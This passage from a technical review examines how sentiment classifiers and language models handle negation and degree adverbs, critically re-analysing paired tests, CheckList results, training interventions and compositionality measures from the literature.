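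"Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank" compares the RNTN with three other models. Bigram Naive Bayes counts words and pairs of neighbouring words. The plain recursive network uses the parse tree but has no tensor. The matrix-vector network gives every word a matrix as well as a vector, so "not" can change the words beside it in its own way.

| Model | Negated positive | Pairs out of 21 | Negated negative | Pairs out of 11 |
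|---|---|---|---|---|
| bigram Naive Bayes | 19.0% | 4 | 27.3% | 3 |
| plain recursive network | 33.3% | 7 | 45.5% | 5 |
| matrix-vector network | 52.4% | 11 | 54.6% | 6 |
| RNTN | 71.4% | 15 | 81.8% | 9 |

The size of the second set is uncertain. Socher, Perelygin and colleagues report 21 positive and 21 negative sentences in *Supplementary Material*, but no whole number out of 21 gives the percentages for the negative sentences (17 out of 21 is 81.0%, not 81.8%). All four percentages fit 11 or 22 pairs, apart from a small rounding difference.

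The samples are too small to rank models with similar scores. In the first set, the RNTN beat the matrix-vector network by four pairs. If the two models were equally good and differed on only those four pairs, one of them would get all four right by chance one time in eight. The RNTN's lead of 11 pairs over bigram Naive Bayes is much harder to attribute to chance.

The 81.8% is also weaker evidence than the 71.4%, although it is higher. A model whose output changed at random after each edit would pass the second test about half the time, so the plain recursive network and the matrix-vector network did no better than chance. The average size of the change is stronger evidence. Negating a negative sentence raised the RNTN's positive activation by 0.35, while the other three models' activation moved by only 0.01, up or down.

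Many of the pairs differ by more than a negator. The supplement prints ten of the positive sentences with their negated versions, and only three of those versions add a single negator and change nothing else. "I just loved every minute of this film" becomes "I didn't like a single minute of this film", which also replaces the verb. In another pair, "a pretty amazing accomplishment" becomes "a failed accomplishment". That version has no negator, and a model could classify it correctly by treating "failed" as a negative word.

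One of the negative pairs contains an amplifier. When "It's just incredibly dull" becomes "It's definitely not dull", the RNTN correctly changes its label from negative to neutral. But in the printed tree for the first sentence, the network makes the strength error described earlier and rates "incredibly dull" as milder than "dull", perhaps because it scores "incredibly" as positive. Socher and colleagues did not test amplifiers systematically, so the tree doesn't show how often such errors occur.

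### Editing reviews to make classifiers fail

In the 2017 "Build It Break It" competition, some teams built sentiment classifiers and others edited film reviews to make the classifiers fail. Mahler, Cheung and colleagues, who describe their entry in *Breaking NLP* (2017), submitted 99 pairs, each with an original sentence and an edited one. The organisers ran six systems on them. A pair "breaks" a system if the system gets one sentence right and the other wrong. On average, the pairs broke a system 72.6% of the time.

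For comparison, a system that guessed positive or negative at random would break on half of the pairs. A system that ignored every edit would give both sentences the same label, so it would break on all 87 pairs whose correct labels differ and on none of the 12 whose labels match, or 88% in total. The six systems were between these two rates, but their average includes two neural systems that sometimes answered "neutral", which was never a correct label. If a system answered "neutral" for both sentences, the pair didn't count as a break.

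Some of the most effective edits changed a single modifier. Four of the six systems misjudged a sentence after the team removed "not" from "he has not quite brought it off". Five failed when "just too dumb to make the grade" became "just dumb enough to make the grade". The degree word decides the polarity in that pair, so even binary labels are enough to show when a model ignores it. Mahler and colleagues group negators with comparatives such as "laugh less than", so there is no separate break rate for negators.

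Mahler and colleagues added "not" to "This is one of the worst movies of the year", and none of the systems failed the test. They had labelled both sentences negative, reasoning that a film can be bad without being among the worst. A system that ignored "not" would therefore have passed. They concede that negative words left in a sentence may explain such successes.

### "Bill has never done anything terrible"

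Verma, Kim and Walter (2018), in *Syntactical Analysis of the Weaknesses of Sentiment Analyzers*, tested Google's commercial sentiment service and the software package Stanford CoreNLP, whose sentiment analyser is based on the RNTN. They wrote 150 sentences in ten groups of 15. Six groups have a negator and "anything", as in "Bill has never done anything terrible". "Anything" is a negative polarity item, an expression that mostly occurs in negated sentences and similar contexts. The other four groups contain control sentences such as "Bill has done something terrible".

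Neither system classified any of the 90 negated sentences correctly. On the 60 controls, Google's service got 51 right and CoreNLP 28.

The scoring makes the result look worse than it is. Verma and colleagues accepted only the label "positive", because they took the sentence to mean that Bill has good character, and counted "neutral" as wrong. Human ratings of negated criticism give little support for such a strict rule. Half of the negated sentences also have subjects such as "exactly half". "Exactly half had never done anything terrible" suggests that the other half had, so the sentence is hardly positive.

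The 15 sentences of the form "Bill has not done anything terrible" avoid this problem because both systems labelled all of them negative, which is wrong whether the correct answer is positive or neutral. Google's service also labelled 12 of the 15 matching controls negative, as one would expect if it ignored "not".

CoreNLP, by contrast, labelled only five of the 15 controls negative, so adding a negator and changing "something" to "anything" made its predictions more negative, when it should have made them less negative. CoreNLP may have learned to treat "not" itself as negative, which would fit the tree for "definitely not dull", where the RNTN labels "not" negative. But the test can't separate the effect of "not" from that of "anything".

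Verma and colleagues conclude that models of this class are fundamentally unable to handle such sentences. A test of fifteen adjectives in one sentence frame can't support such a general claim, and a fine-tuned transformer soon did well on a similar test, though the scoring was looser.

### CheckList

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents CheckList, a method and software tool based on ideas from software testing. It has three types of test. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple sentences with known labels. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the label, such as replacing one city with another. A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the score in a particular direction, or at least not in the opposite one.

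Most sentences for the first type come from templates. The template "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}" has three slots, which the software fills with every combination of words from a set of lists, producing sentences such as "I didn't love the flight" and "I can't say I recommend the food". Google's service failed on 76.4% of these sentences.

Ribeiro and colleagues ran the tests on commercial services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and on BERT-base and RoBERTa-base after fine-tuning both on SST-2. Those two models predict only positive or negative, so the researchers counted a prediction as neutral when the probability of positive was between one third and two thirds. The table gives failure rates.

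| Test sentence | Accepted answers | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The food is not poor. | positive, neutral | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| This aircraft is not private. | neutral | 40.4% | 39.6% | 74.2% | 98.4% | 95.4% |
| I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't. | positive, neutral | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great. | negative | 98.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 74.0% | 30.2% |

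These sentences are not paired with unnegated versions, but other tests in the suite can serve as controls. On short sentences with plain sentiment words, such as "I despised that aircraft", Google's service failed 15.0% of the time and BERT never failed. Negation therefore causes most of the failures on sentences like "The food is not poor".

In the second row, BERT and RoBERTa fail on nearly all negated neutral sentences, but they also fail on 94.6% and 81.8% of the controls, which are neutral sentences without a negator, such as "The company is Australian". The models' training data had no neutral class, so these failures provide almost no evidence about how they handle negation.

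For negated criticism, the researchers accept either "positive" or "neutral". This is less strict than Verma and colleagues' approach but still catches models that ignore "not". It misses models that treat "not poor" as high praise. *Multilingual CheckList* (2022) similarly accepts either "negative" or "neutral" for negated praise, such as "This is not a great aircraft".

In the last two rows, the negator is far from the sentiment word or comes after it. "It wasn't" doesn't repeat "awful", so a model has to recover the missing word from the first half of the sentence. The commercial services failed on almost every example. RoBERTa had trouble mainly with the long interruption, which suggests that much of the difficulty with "it wasn't" was specific to the weaker models.

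The open-source suite also has sentiment tests for intensifiers and reducers (amplifiers and downtoners), but Ribeiro and colleagues report no failure rates for them. Their only intensifier result is for reading comprehension. Given that Anna is worried about a project and Matthew is extremely worried, a BERT-large model failed on 91.3% of questions asking who is least worried. That task requires comparing two people, so the figure doesn't measure how well a sentiment classifier distinguishes "good" from "extremely good".

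*Not wacky vs. definitely wacky* (2023) tested how well BERT and RoBERTa predict an adverb from its context before any fine-tuning. The models separated classes of degree adverb only weakly, and often failed to distinguish these adverbs from negators, even where a negator would have made the text contradict itself.

Classifiers with high benchmark scores could still fail on negation after CheckList. *SYNTHEVAL* (2024) tested two fine-tuned binary classifiers that scored 92.4% and 91.0% on SST-2's validation set. On one negation template, their accuracies were 46.9% and 70.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

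### Prompted language models

Few published tests of this kind cover sentiment in large language models. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Functionality learning through specification instructions*, ran the CheckList suite on seven models, the largest of which was GPT-3.5. Adding a written rule to the prompt for each phenomenon in the suite helped only models with about three billion parameters or more. Their main scores are averages over the whole suite, so they don't show how the models did on negation.

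Luz de Araujo and Roth also had the models explain which rules applied before answering. In a sample of 40 explanations by GPT-3.5, from four different tasks, only 21 were correct. Some of the faulty explanations mentioned a negation that wasn't in the text. However, 70% of the faulty explanations came with the right answer, so a model's explanation is poor evidence of how it handled "not".

Racharak and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 chat messages labeled positive, negative or neutral. They edited each message by hand in several ways and reported the results for negation separately. The table shows how often the models gave the expected answer to the edited message.

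| Edit | GPT-4o, no examples | Gemini, no examples | GPT-4o, one example | Gemini, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| negation | 88% | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| vocabulary (such as an added adverb) | 88% | 84% | 88% | 90% |
| typing error | 84% | 86% | 84% | 90% |

GPT-4o handled negation no worse than typing errors. Without an example in the prompt, Gemini did worse on negation, but one example added five correct answers and closed most of the gap. With 50 messages, a pass rate of 78% is compatible with a true rate from about 65% to 87%. Even on the unedited messages, GPT-4o's number of correct answers varied between 45 and 47 across repeated runs with the same prompt.

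The edits also test negation and adverbs less cleanly than the design requires. Racharak and colleagues define the negation edit as one that reverses or adjusts the sentiment, but their example changes "I'm so tired" to "I'm so not energetic", which is still negative. This edit does test negation, because a model that ignored "not" would get the label wrong, but it also changes the adjective. The adverb edit changes "I'm so tired" to "I'm so really tired". The label should stay the same, so a model that ignores "really" passes.

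In the same paper, the negation pass rates varied considerably by task, falling to 66% for GPT-4o and 60% for Gemini on yes-or-no questions without background text. One of the edits changes "common" to "not uncommon", which should leave the answer unchanged.

The largest recent test of paired prompts covers question answering and has no sentiment task. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) uses 105,048 examples built from six benchmarks that cover factual questions, logical reasoning and questions about images. The researchers inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into each question and examined only cases where the model had answered the original question correctly. A model that answers "Madrid" when asked for the capital of Spain should name another city when asked what is not the capital of Spain.

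Between 37% and 71% of the answers stayed the same, depending on the model. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%, so the problem isn't confined to small or old models. Models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it. Yoon and colleagues also trace the mechanism inside several open models, which a later section covers.

These rates don't apply to sentiment classification. To answer a negated question, a model has to avoid the answer it learned and produce a different one, with no fixed list to choose from. A sentiment classifier chooses among two to five labels, and its training data contain plenty of sentences like "It's not good". People also rarely ask what is not the capital of a country, so a model may default to answering the ordinary question. The test does show that recent models can fail to act on a negator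 in a short, simple text.

Other tests from 2026 confirm that performance varies with the task and the wording:

- In translation, language models keep negation almost perfectly, according to *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026).
- On ethical questions, *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026) found that open-source models disagreed 80% of the time with statements such as "They should NOT rob the store". Commercial models did so much less often.
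- Of the 29 models in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), 25 did better when a question had a negative prefix than when it had "not".

The choice of criterion matters here as much as it did for Socher and colleagues. In *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026), models responded to the negator in over 95% of prompts, but their accuracy on negated prompts was mostly between 53% and 64%. These models would have scored nearly perfectly on a test that counts any movement in the right direction as correct.

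There is even less recent evidence on degree adverbs. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) studies whether words such as "slightly" lead a language model to choose numerical actions in the right order, for example a smaller adjustment for a weaker word. This resembles an amplifier test, but it concerns instructions to a software tool. None of these 2025 and 2026 tests measures whether a language model rates "extremely good" above "good", or whether it places "not terrible" where readers do. The sentiment results for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash come from 50 messages, and the makers of both models have since replaced them, so the results give little idea of how current models would do.

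### From templates to natural text

A failure rate on a template is not an error rate on real reviews. BERT failed on 84.8% of the sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". Yet it classified 91.5% of the SST-2 validation sentences with some form of negation correctly, only about a point below its accuracy on the whole set. RoBERTa reached 93.9%. Both results can be true because the overall error rate depends on how common each construction is:

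$$\text{error rate} = \sum_c \text{share}_c \times \text{failure rate}_c$$

BERT misclassified 8.5% of the natural sentences with negation. If it failed on the "it wasn't" construction as often in these sentences as in the template, the construction could appear in at most a tenth of them, even if it caused every error. Real sentences also contain other clues, and Hossain and colleagues judged most of the negations in SST-2 unimportant for the label. A template removes these clues on purpose, so it helps find a weakness but gives a poor estimate of how often users will run into it.

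Published failure rates also come from selected tests. Ribeiro and colleagues chose tests with high failure rates for their table, and Mahler and colleagues wrote their edits to defeat the systems, so neither set of figures measures how often systems fail on negation in general.

Large numbers of sentences can make a template test look more thorough than it is. In a study by Ribeiro and colleagues, people with access to templates produced an average of 198 cases per test, compared with seven for people without any help. But a thousand sentences from one template still test only one construction. If a model fails on all of them, the tester has found one weakness, and margins of error that treat the sentences as independent will be far too narrow.

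Differences in subject matter can also affect the results. BERT and RoBERTa were trained on film reviews, while the CheckList sentences are about airlines. Edited reviews stay closer to the training data but may sound odd. Mahler and colleagues admit that "has quite brought it off" strikes many readers as archaic or pretentious, and they could not check how natural their sentences were.

The main problem with these tests is that the testers usually decide the right answer themselves. Their judgment is reliable for "I didn't love the flight" but not for "not one of the worst movies", and it is even less reliable for adverbs whose effect varies from word to word. It would be more reliable to take SST sentences that contain a modifier, delete the modifier, and collect new ratings of both versions from the same readers. The difference between the two ratings would be the change a model should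 predict, and the sentences would keep the vocabulary and distracting details of real reviews.

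## Changing the training to find what was missing

A paired test can show that a model mishandles "not", but it can't show why. The model may be unable to represent how "not" changes the meaning of the phrase it modifies, or its training may never have required this. Researchers can distinguish between these explanations by training the same model on different data.

If a model misclassifies negated sentences but classifies them correctly after extra training on negation, the network can evidently represent the difference, and the earlier training probably lacked the necessary signal. Extra training cannot fix a linear classifier on single words in the same way, because no training data can teach it to reverse both "good" and "bad" after "not".

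The inference fails if the extra training would have improved any kind of sentence, so the gain on negated sentences has to exceed the gain on other sentences of similar difficulty. It also fails if the model has learned a narrow rule that happens to fit the test, which is especially likely when the same program generates both the training and the test sentences. If the extra training doesn't help, the model may still have the capacity to handle negation, because the training signal may have been too weak or of the wrong kind.

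### Phrases instead of sentences

A model trained only on whole sentences gets one label for "The movie was not great" and must infer which words determine it. SST also has human labels for phrases like "great" and "not great". Barnes and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of BERT on SST's 8,544 training sentences and another on 155,019 labelled phrases. They compared the two on their 836 hard sentences, which four models had all misclassified.

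The table shows some of their categories. The counts are the whole numbers that fit the published percentages.

| Category | Trained on sentences | Trained on phrases | Correct sentences | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 23.0% | 31.1% | 192 to 260 of 836 | 11% |
| amplifier | 13.9% | 31.9% | 10 to 23 of 72 | 21% |
| negation | 23.9% | 38.6% | 21 to 34 of 88 | 19% |
| reducer (downtoner) | 7.7% | 23.1% | 1 to 3 of 13 | 17% |
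| idioms | 13.7% | 23.1% | 16 to 27 of 117 | 11% |
| world knowledge | 14.9% | 21.6% | 11 to 16 of 74 | 8% |
| comparative | 11.7% | 13.3% | 7 to 8 of 60 | 2% |
| irony | 20.8% | 18.8% | 10 to 9 of 48 | -3% |
| shifter | 33.3% | 24.4% | 15 to 11 of 45 | -13% |

The last column corresponds to what Barnes and colleagues call relative improvement. It is the share of the first model's errors that disappeared, not the percentage by which accuracy rose. If accuracy goes from $a$ to $a'$, it is

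$$\frac{a' - a}{1 - a}$$

For negation, a rise of 14.7 points removes 19% of the errors. The paper reports 19.6% for world knowledge and counts it among the categories that improved greatly, but the accuracies printed beside it give only 8%, which is below average. The corrected figure supports the paper's main conclusion that phrase labels mostly teach compositional sentiment.

The main flaw is in how the hard set was selected. Each of the six datasets had its own copy of BERT, and the copy trained on SST had misclassified every SST sentence in the hard set. As Barnes and colleagues note, it therefore scores zero on those 361 sentences. All 192 of its correct answers come from the other 475 sentences, such as tweets and product reviews, that other copies had misclassified.

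The phrase-trained model cannot score below zero on the SST sentences, so some gain is almost certain. Even a model retrained on the same sentences from a different random start would get a few of them right. If the phrase-trained model did no better than before on the other 475 sentences, getting just 68 of the 361 SST sentences right (19%) would account for the whole improvement. On the full SST test set, where a model can also do worse than before, accuracy rose only from 53.0% to 55.1%, a gain of about 46 sentences out of 2,210.

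This built-in gain should be largest in categories with many SST sentences. Barnes and colleagues don't break the categories down by dataset, but starting accuracy is a rough guide, since a category full of SST sentences has to start low. Amplifiers gained 18 points, while idioms, world knowledge and comparatives, which started at about the same accuracy, gained 9, 7 and 2. Negation gained 15 points, while irony and mixed sentiment, which started near it, lost 2 and gained 5 respectively. So the modifiers probably benefited beyond the built-in gain, although each comparison rests on about a dozen sentences. The figure for reducers means very little because it comes from only 13 sentences.

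Two other results make alternative explanations hard to dismiss. Accuracy on sentences with emoji rose from 33.3% to 50.0%, the largest error reduction, although film reviews are unlikely to teach a model about emoji. Accuracy on shifters such as "miss" fell, although learning a general way to combine words should have improved it. The phrases may instead have taught the model what individual common modifiers do.

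The phrase data also contain 18 times as many labelled texts, including ratings of single words, from which a model can learn vocabulary. A fairer comparison would add the same number of labelled phrases without negators or degree adverbs. If accuracy on negation rose just as much, labels for phrases like "not great" would not be the cause of the improvement.

### Scope as a second task

Researchers can also give a model the missing information directly by marking which words a negator affects. In *Improving sentiment analysis with multi-task learning of negation*, Barnes, Velldal and Øvrelid (2020) trained one network both to find negators and their scopes and to classify sentiment.

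The network has two stacked BiLSTMs, and the lower one reads the word vectors. For the negation task, its output goes to a conditional random field, which chooses the most probable sequence of tags, marking each word as a negator, part of a scope or neither. For the sentiment task, the upper BiLSTM receives the lower one's output vectors, rather than the predicted tags, together with the original word vectors. The network then takes the highest value of each vector entry across the sentence and passes the result to a softmax layer.

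Training alternates between one pass through the sentiment data and one through the negation data. The comparison model has the same layers and the same number of parameters but trains only on sentiment, so extra capacity can't explain a gain. The negation data comes from either the SFU Review Corpus, a collection of consumer reviews (800 training sentences), or stories by Arthur Conan Doyle (848 negated training sentences). Both are annotated for which words are negated, but not for how negation changes sentiment.

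| Training | SST-2 | SST-5 | Tweets, 2 classes | Tweets, 3 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentiment only | 84.6% | 46.5% | 84.0% | 67.3% |
| with negation in reviews | 86.0% | 46.8% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| with negation in stories | 85.4% | 47.3% | 83.5% | 67.8% |

These are averages over five runs. The gains are small, and Barnes, Velldal and Øvrelid found them significant in four of the eight comparisons. They also come only partly from sentences with negation. On SST-2, accuracy rose by 2.2 points on the 319 test sentences with a negator (about seven more correct) and by 1.3 points on the 1,502 without one (about twenty more). On SST-5, accuracy on negated sentences fell by 0.4 points. Scope labels could plausibly help more with two classes than with five, because knowing that "good" is negated doesn't determine whether the result is neutral, negative or very negative.

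The researchers suggest that learning about negation also helps the model with sentiment words that appear in its training data only after a negator. Alternatively, a second task may simply make training more stable. Some of their controls count against that, since tagging parts of speech or broad word meanings lowered accuracy on SST-5. But as few as ten negation sentences improved SST-2 accuracy, and ten sentences are hardly enough to teach a network scope. When the researchers trained the lower BiLSTM on negation first and on sentiment afterwards, it began with much better scope detection (scoring 89 against 75 on the reviews), yet sentiment accuracy improved less than with joint training.

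In another version of the experiment, training on SST's phrase labels helped more than the negation task did, and adding the negation task brought a further small gain. The two kinds of signal therefore seem to overlap only partly.

A follow-up, *Multi-task Learning of Negation and Speculation for Targeted Sentiment Classification* (Moore and Barnes, 2020), gives clearer evidence because it has test sentences made to test negation. It studies models that must find what a reviewer is judging and then decide the polarity towards it. Moore and Barnes added negators to restaurant and laptop reviews and annotated the polarity again. For example, adding "not" before "good" in "this is good, inexpensive sushi" makes the opinion of the sushi negative. They also kept the sentences that already had negators.

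The table gives F1 scores on these negated sets, where an answer counts only if both the target and its polarity are right. "Fixed vectors" give a word the same vector in every sentence. The "pretrained" columns use vectors from a language model already trained on millions of reviews.

| Second task | Laptops, fixed vectors | Restaurants, fixed vectors | Laptops, pretrained | Restaurants, pretrained |
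|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 29.3 | 40.4 | 38.1 | 50.7 |
| negation in stories | 32.3 | 43.3 | 40.0 | 50.4 |
| negation in reviews | 34.0 | 45.2 | 39.2 | 50.8 |
| parts of speech | 30.4 | 41.4 | 38.2 | 49.5 |

With fixed vectors, training on the negation tasks raises scores on negated sentences by 3.8 points on average, while the part-of-speech task adds one point. The negation tasks barely change scores on the ordinary test sets. The improvement comes from better polarity decisions rather than from finding more targets. A gain that comes mainly from negation data and appears only on negated sentences would be expected if the first model lacked information about negation.

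With pretrained vectors, training on the negation tasks adds only about 0.7 points. Moore and Barnes infer that pretraining already supplies much of what these tasks teach. Pretraining alone raises scores on the negated sets by 9.6 points, but it also raises scores on the ordinary sets by 7.2, so most of its benefit isn't specific to negation. Neither kind of training comes close to solving the problem, since scores on the negated sets are on average 24 points below those on the ordinary sets.

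### Negated copies of film reviews

BERT has the benefit of pretraining and still fails on some very short negated phrases. Tao and Kamata, in *Lightweight Adaptation of BERT for Negation Sentiment Classification*, a 2026 paper for the ICAIIC conference, tried to repair this with a brief second round of fine-tuning. They built the examples automatically:

1. They took texts of at most 12 words from SST-2's training set, leaving out any with "not" or with contrast words such as "but".
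2. They kept a text only if it contained exactly one word from a list of 12 positive and 10 negative words, and only if that word matched the text's label.
3. They put "not" in front of the word and reversed the label, so a positive "occasionally enjoyable" became a negative "occasionally not enjoyable".

They set aside 400 pairs for testing, half with positive originals and half with negative ones. They added another 1,765 negated texts to the training data, increasing it by about 3%. After two epochs (full passes through the data) on SST-2, the model trained for one more on the enlarged set.

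| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| original texts correct | 99.75% | 99.75% |
| negated texts correct | 76.0% | 99.75% |
| both texts in a pair correct | 75.75% | 99.5% |
| SST-2 validation set | 92.89% | 91.74% |

Errors on the negated texts fell from 96 to one, while errors on the validation set rose from 62 to 72. Tao and Kamata regard the validation result as nearly unchanged, and a difference of ten sentences out of 872 could be due to chance. If the new errors are in sentences with irrelevant negation, that would suggest the model now reverses sentiment too readily.

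They conclude that BERT can represent negation and lacked only suitable examples. The first claim is well supported, but the second is harder to accept because negation is common in SST-2. Hossain and colleagues found it in 16% of the whole dataset, and if that share also holds for the training set, BERT had already been trained on nearly 11,000 texts with some form of negation. More likely, it lacked examples of one pattern, in which "not" comes directly before a sentiment word and nothing else in the text indicates the correct label. Some of these texts are also odd English, such as "the people who not loved the 1989 paradiso", which the model misclassified both times.

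The near-perfect score also doesn't show that the model combines "not" with its argument. The training and test texts come from the same rule and the same 22 words, so a model could succeed by memorizing 22 word pairs, such as "not good" and "not hated". Even a linear classifier that counts pairs of neighbouring words could do that. The test texts may also overlap with the training texts. Tao and Kamata excluded the exact texts they tested on, but SST-2's training set consists largely of phrases nested inside one another, so a longer phrase containing the same words could have stayed in the training set.

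The original texts in the test pairs come from the data BERT was first trained on, so the starting gap between 99.75% and 76.0% looks larger than it would on new text. A more informative experiment would negate half of the 22 words in training and test on the other half, with "never" and "isn't" as well as "not". It would also need a control model trained for a third epoch on the ordinary data.

### What reversed labels teach about "not bad"

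Automatically reversing the label assumes that negation reverses sentiment, which fits human ratings poorly. Kiritchenko and Mohammad measured how much negation raises the ratings of negative words. The average rise would take a word at -0.6 to about 0.2, the edge of positive, but a word at -0.9 only to around neutral. Tao and Kamata's rule labels negative words as positive after "not", and the negative list includes "terrible", "awful", "horrible" and "worst".

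The reversed label, positive, is defensible for "not bad" if positive and negative are the only choices. But training with cross-entropy pushes the model to give "not bad" as high a positive probability as "good", when a probability only a little above one half would be closer to what readers think. It also pushes the model toward a confident negative prediction for "not excellent", which should be near neutral.

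The test can't detect this mistake, because its labels come from the same rule. A model that rightly treated "not terrible" as neither clearly positive nor clearly negative would lose points, so some of the 96 original errors may have been reasonable answers. The rule would do more harm with five classes. If it turned very negative into very positive, it would place "not terrible" two classes away from neutral.

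Tao and Kamata acknowledge that "not good" is often closer to neutral than to strongly negative, and that mechanical reversal can give wrong labels. Phrase-level training avoids this problem because people have rated the negated phrases directly. Zhu and colleagues' 1,845 training pairs from SST would provide about as many examples as Tao and Kamata's program did.

### Separating sentences from their negations

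Another approach changes the vectors a model computes for whole sentences. Models that learn word meanings from context tend to give a sentence and its negation similar vectors, since the two share nearly all their words. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025), Truong, Verspoor and colleagues trained MPNet, a BERT-type model, to make these vectors less similar.

They asked GPT-3.5 to write four negated versions of each sentence. One negates the verb, one has a word such as "no" or "never", one has a prefix or suffix such as "un-", and one has a word of opposite meaning. GPT-3.5 also wrote two hedged versions, with expressions of uncertainty like "probably" or "not entirely clear". After filtering, about 31,000 sentences remained, which gave 248,000 triples of an original sentence $q$, a hedged version $p^+$ and a negated version $p^-$. The training loss for each original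 sentence is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{\text{sim}(q,p^+)}}{e^{\text{sim}(q,p^+)} + \sum e^{\text{sim}(q,p^-)}}$$

where sim is the cosine similarity of two vectors, a measure of how closely they point in the same direction. The loss falls when the original moves closer to the hedged version and away from the negated ones.

In one example, the similarity between "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" dropped from 0.81 to 0.39. For "There is no doubt that global warming is real", it rose from 0.78 to 0.85. The second result is encouraging because the sentence contains "no", and a model that merely reacted to negators would have lowered the similarity.

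The average score on four negation benchmarks rose from 32.1 to 54.2. These benchmarks cover document search and sentence similarity, not sentiment. The average over 56 general datasets fell from 58.8 to 57.1, but the average over the text classification datasets among them rose from 65.1 to 69.7. Truong and colleagues report that scores on sentiment datasets improved greatly, and suggest this is because opinions contain a lot of hedging and negation. They give no separate figures for sentences with negators, so the improvement could also be general. An earlier model trained on simpler negated pairs scored slightly higher on classification, at 70.8.

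Varied negation is an advantage over a rule that only inserts "not". *Generating Diverse Negations from Affirmative Sentences* (2024) has a similar aim and describes a method that produces negated verbs, other negated expressions, and negative prefixes or suffixes. Neither method supplies sentiment labels, so a classifier could learn that "not bad" is far from "bad" without learning whether it is neutral or positive.

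### Degree adverbs

Training experiments on degree adverbs are much rarer. Qian and colleagues added a training penalty for intensity words, and the SST phrase experiment gives a result for amplifiers, but neither includes pairs that differ only in the adverb.

Some of the hedged sentences in Truong and colleagues' data contain downtoners, since the list of hedging words includes "slightly", "somewhat" and "rather". Training on these sentences may make a model worse at judging strength. The loss pulls every hedged sentence towards its original, which trains the model to treat "slightly good" as nearly the same as "good", even though five-class labels can depend on the difference. The list also includes "unlikely", which Zhu and colleagues found to shift sentiment about as much as a negator.

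Automatic labels are a bigger problem for adverbs than for negators. A program could insert "extremely" and move the label up one class, but an adverb's effect is often too small to justify the change and varies with the word it modifies. Reliable labels for strength would require new human ratings.

Binary labels allow an easier experiment. A program could insert "terribly" or "awfully" before clearly positive adjectives and "incredibly" before clearly negative ones, leaving the labels unchanged. A model that had called "terribly funny" negative could then be retrained on these examples. If it also correctly classified phrases that pair "terribly" with adjectives it never preceded in training, the model would have learned to treat the adverb as a modifier instead of a negative word.

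## Testing composition by swapping parts of a phrase

A model that labels "not good" negative may have combined "not" with "good", but it may also have memorized the phrase, like the lookup that Zhu and colleagues added to their shifting rule. Or it may treat "not" as a negative word. That rule also gives the right label for "not nice" and "not funny", so testing more negated positive words can't distinguish it from composition. The gain that Barnes and colleagues measured from phrase-level training can't show whether a model composes either, since phrase labels also help a model that memorizes.

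Another approach is to compare phrases with each other. The tester replaces one part of a phrase with another of the same sentiment and grammatical type, then checks whether the sentiment of the whole changes. Suppose readers give "good" and "nice" the same score. If the sentiment of a phrase depends only on the sentiment of its parts and how they combine, "not good" and "not nice" must also have the same score. Westerståhl (1998), in *On Mathematical Proofs of the Vacuity of Compositionality*, states the general condition. Let $m$ give the meaning of an expression and let $F$ be a way of combining expressions. Then $m$ is compositional for $F$ exactly when

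$$m(a_i) = m(b_i) \text{ for every } i \;\Rightarrow\; m(F(a_1, \dots, a_k)) = m(F(b_1, \dots, b_k))$$

One pair of phrases that breaks this condition is enough to show a failure. *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (2025) applies the same reasoning to models. If swapping in a synonym changes a model's output, the output must depend on something besides the parts' meanings and the structure.

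Swapping a word for one that people rate about the same can still change their rating of the phrase. In Kiritchenko and Mohammad's study, people rated "good" and "easy" about the same, but "never good" well below "never easy". A model should therefore change its score after a swap when people do, and keep it when they don't. But a model can keep its score when it should and still get negation wrong. For example, a word-count classifier with equal weights for "good" and "nice" gives "not good" and "not nice" the same score, even if it labels both positive.

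### Measuring the departure from the parts

Dankers and Lucas (2023), in *Non-Compositionality in Sentiment*, used swaps to measure how far people's ratings of SST phrases differ from what the parts would suggest. They chose phrases made of two halves, each three to eight words long, and left out phrases on which SST's original judges had disagreed widely, as well as names. For each half, they looked for replacements with the same phrase type and sentiment, first by program and then by hand.

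In a first study, 57 people rated the halves and their replacements separately, to check that their sentiment matched. This left 259 phrases, each with three replacements for each half, which made 1,554 control phrases. In a second study, 90 people rated the phrases and controls on a seven-point scale from 0 to 6, where 3 is neutral. Every item received three ratings.

For a phrase with halves $A$ and $B$, and replacements $A'_1$, $A'_2$ and $A'_3$, the rating for $A$ is

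$$r_A = s(AB) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{n=1}^{3} s(A'_n B)$$

where $s$ is the average human score. The rating for $B$ works the same way. Dankers and Lucas mostly use whichever of the two is further from zero.

For example, "all the excitement of eating oatmeal" is split into "all the excitement" and "of eating oatmeal". People gave the whole phrase 2.00, a little below neutral, and its rating is -3.00, so the three controls used for that rating averaged 2.00 + 3.00 = 5.00, which is clearly positive. Readers know that oatmeal is dull and take "excitement" as sarcasm, but the sarcasm disappears when one half changes. The three-point difference is half the scale, or 1.0 on the scale from -1 to 1, which is about as far as a negator moves a positive word, even though this phrase has no negator.

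Most phrases have ratings much closer to zero. Of the 259 phrases, 67 have ratings more than one point from zero, and chance probably explains many of those. If one person's rating typically differs from the general opinion by 0.8 to 1 point, and the errors are independent and normally distributed, between a tenth and a fifth of perfectly compositional phrases would also be more than one point from zero. The replacements could also differ in sentiment from the originals by up to a point, which adds to the spread. A rating of 3 or 4 is far too large for chance to explain.

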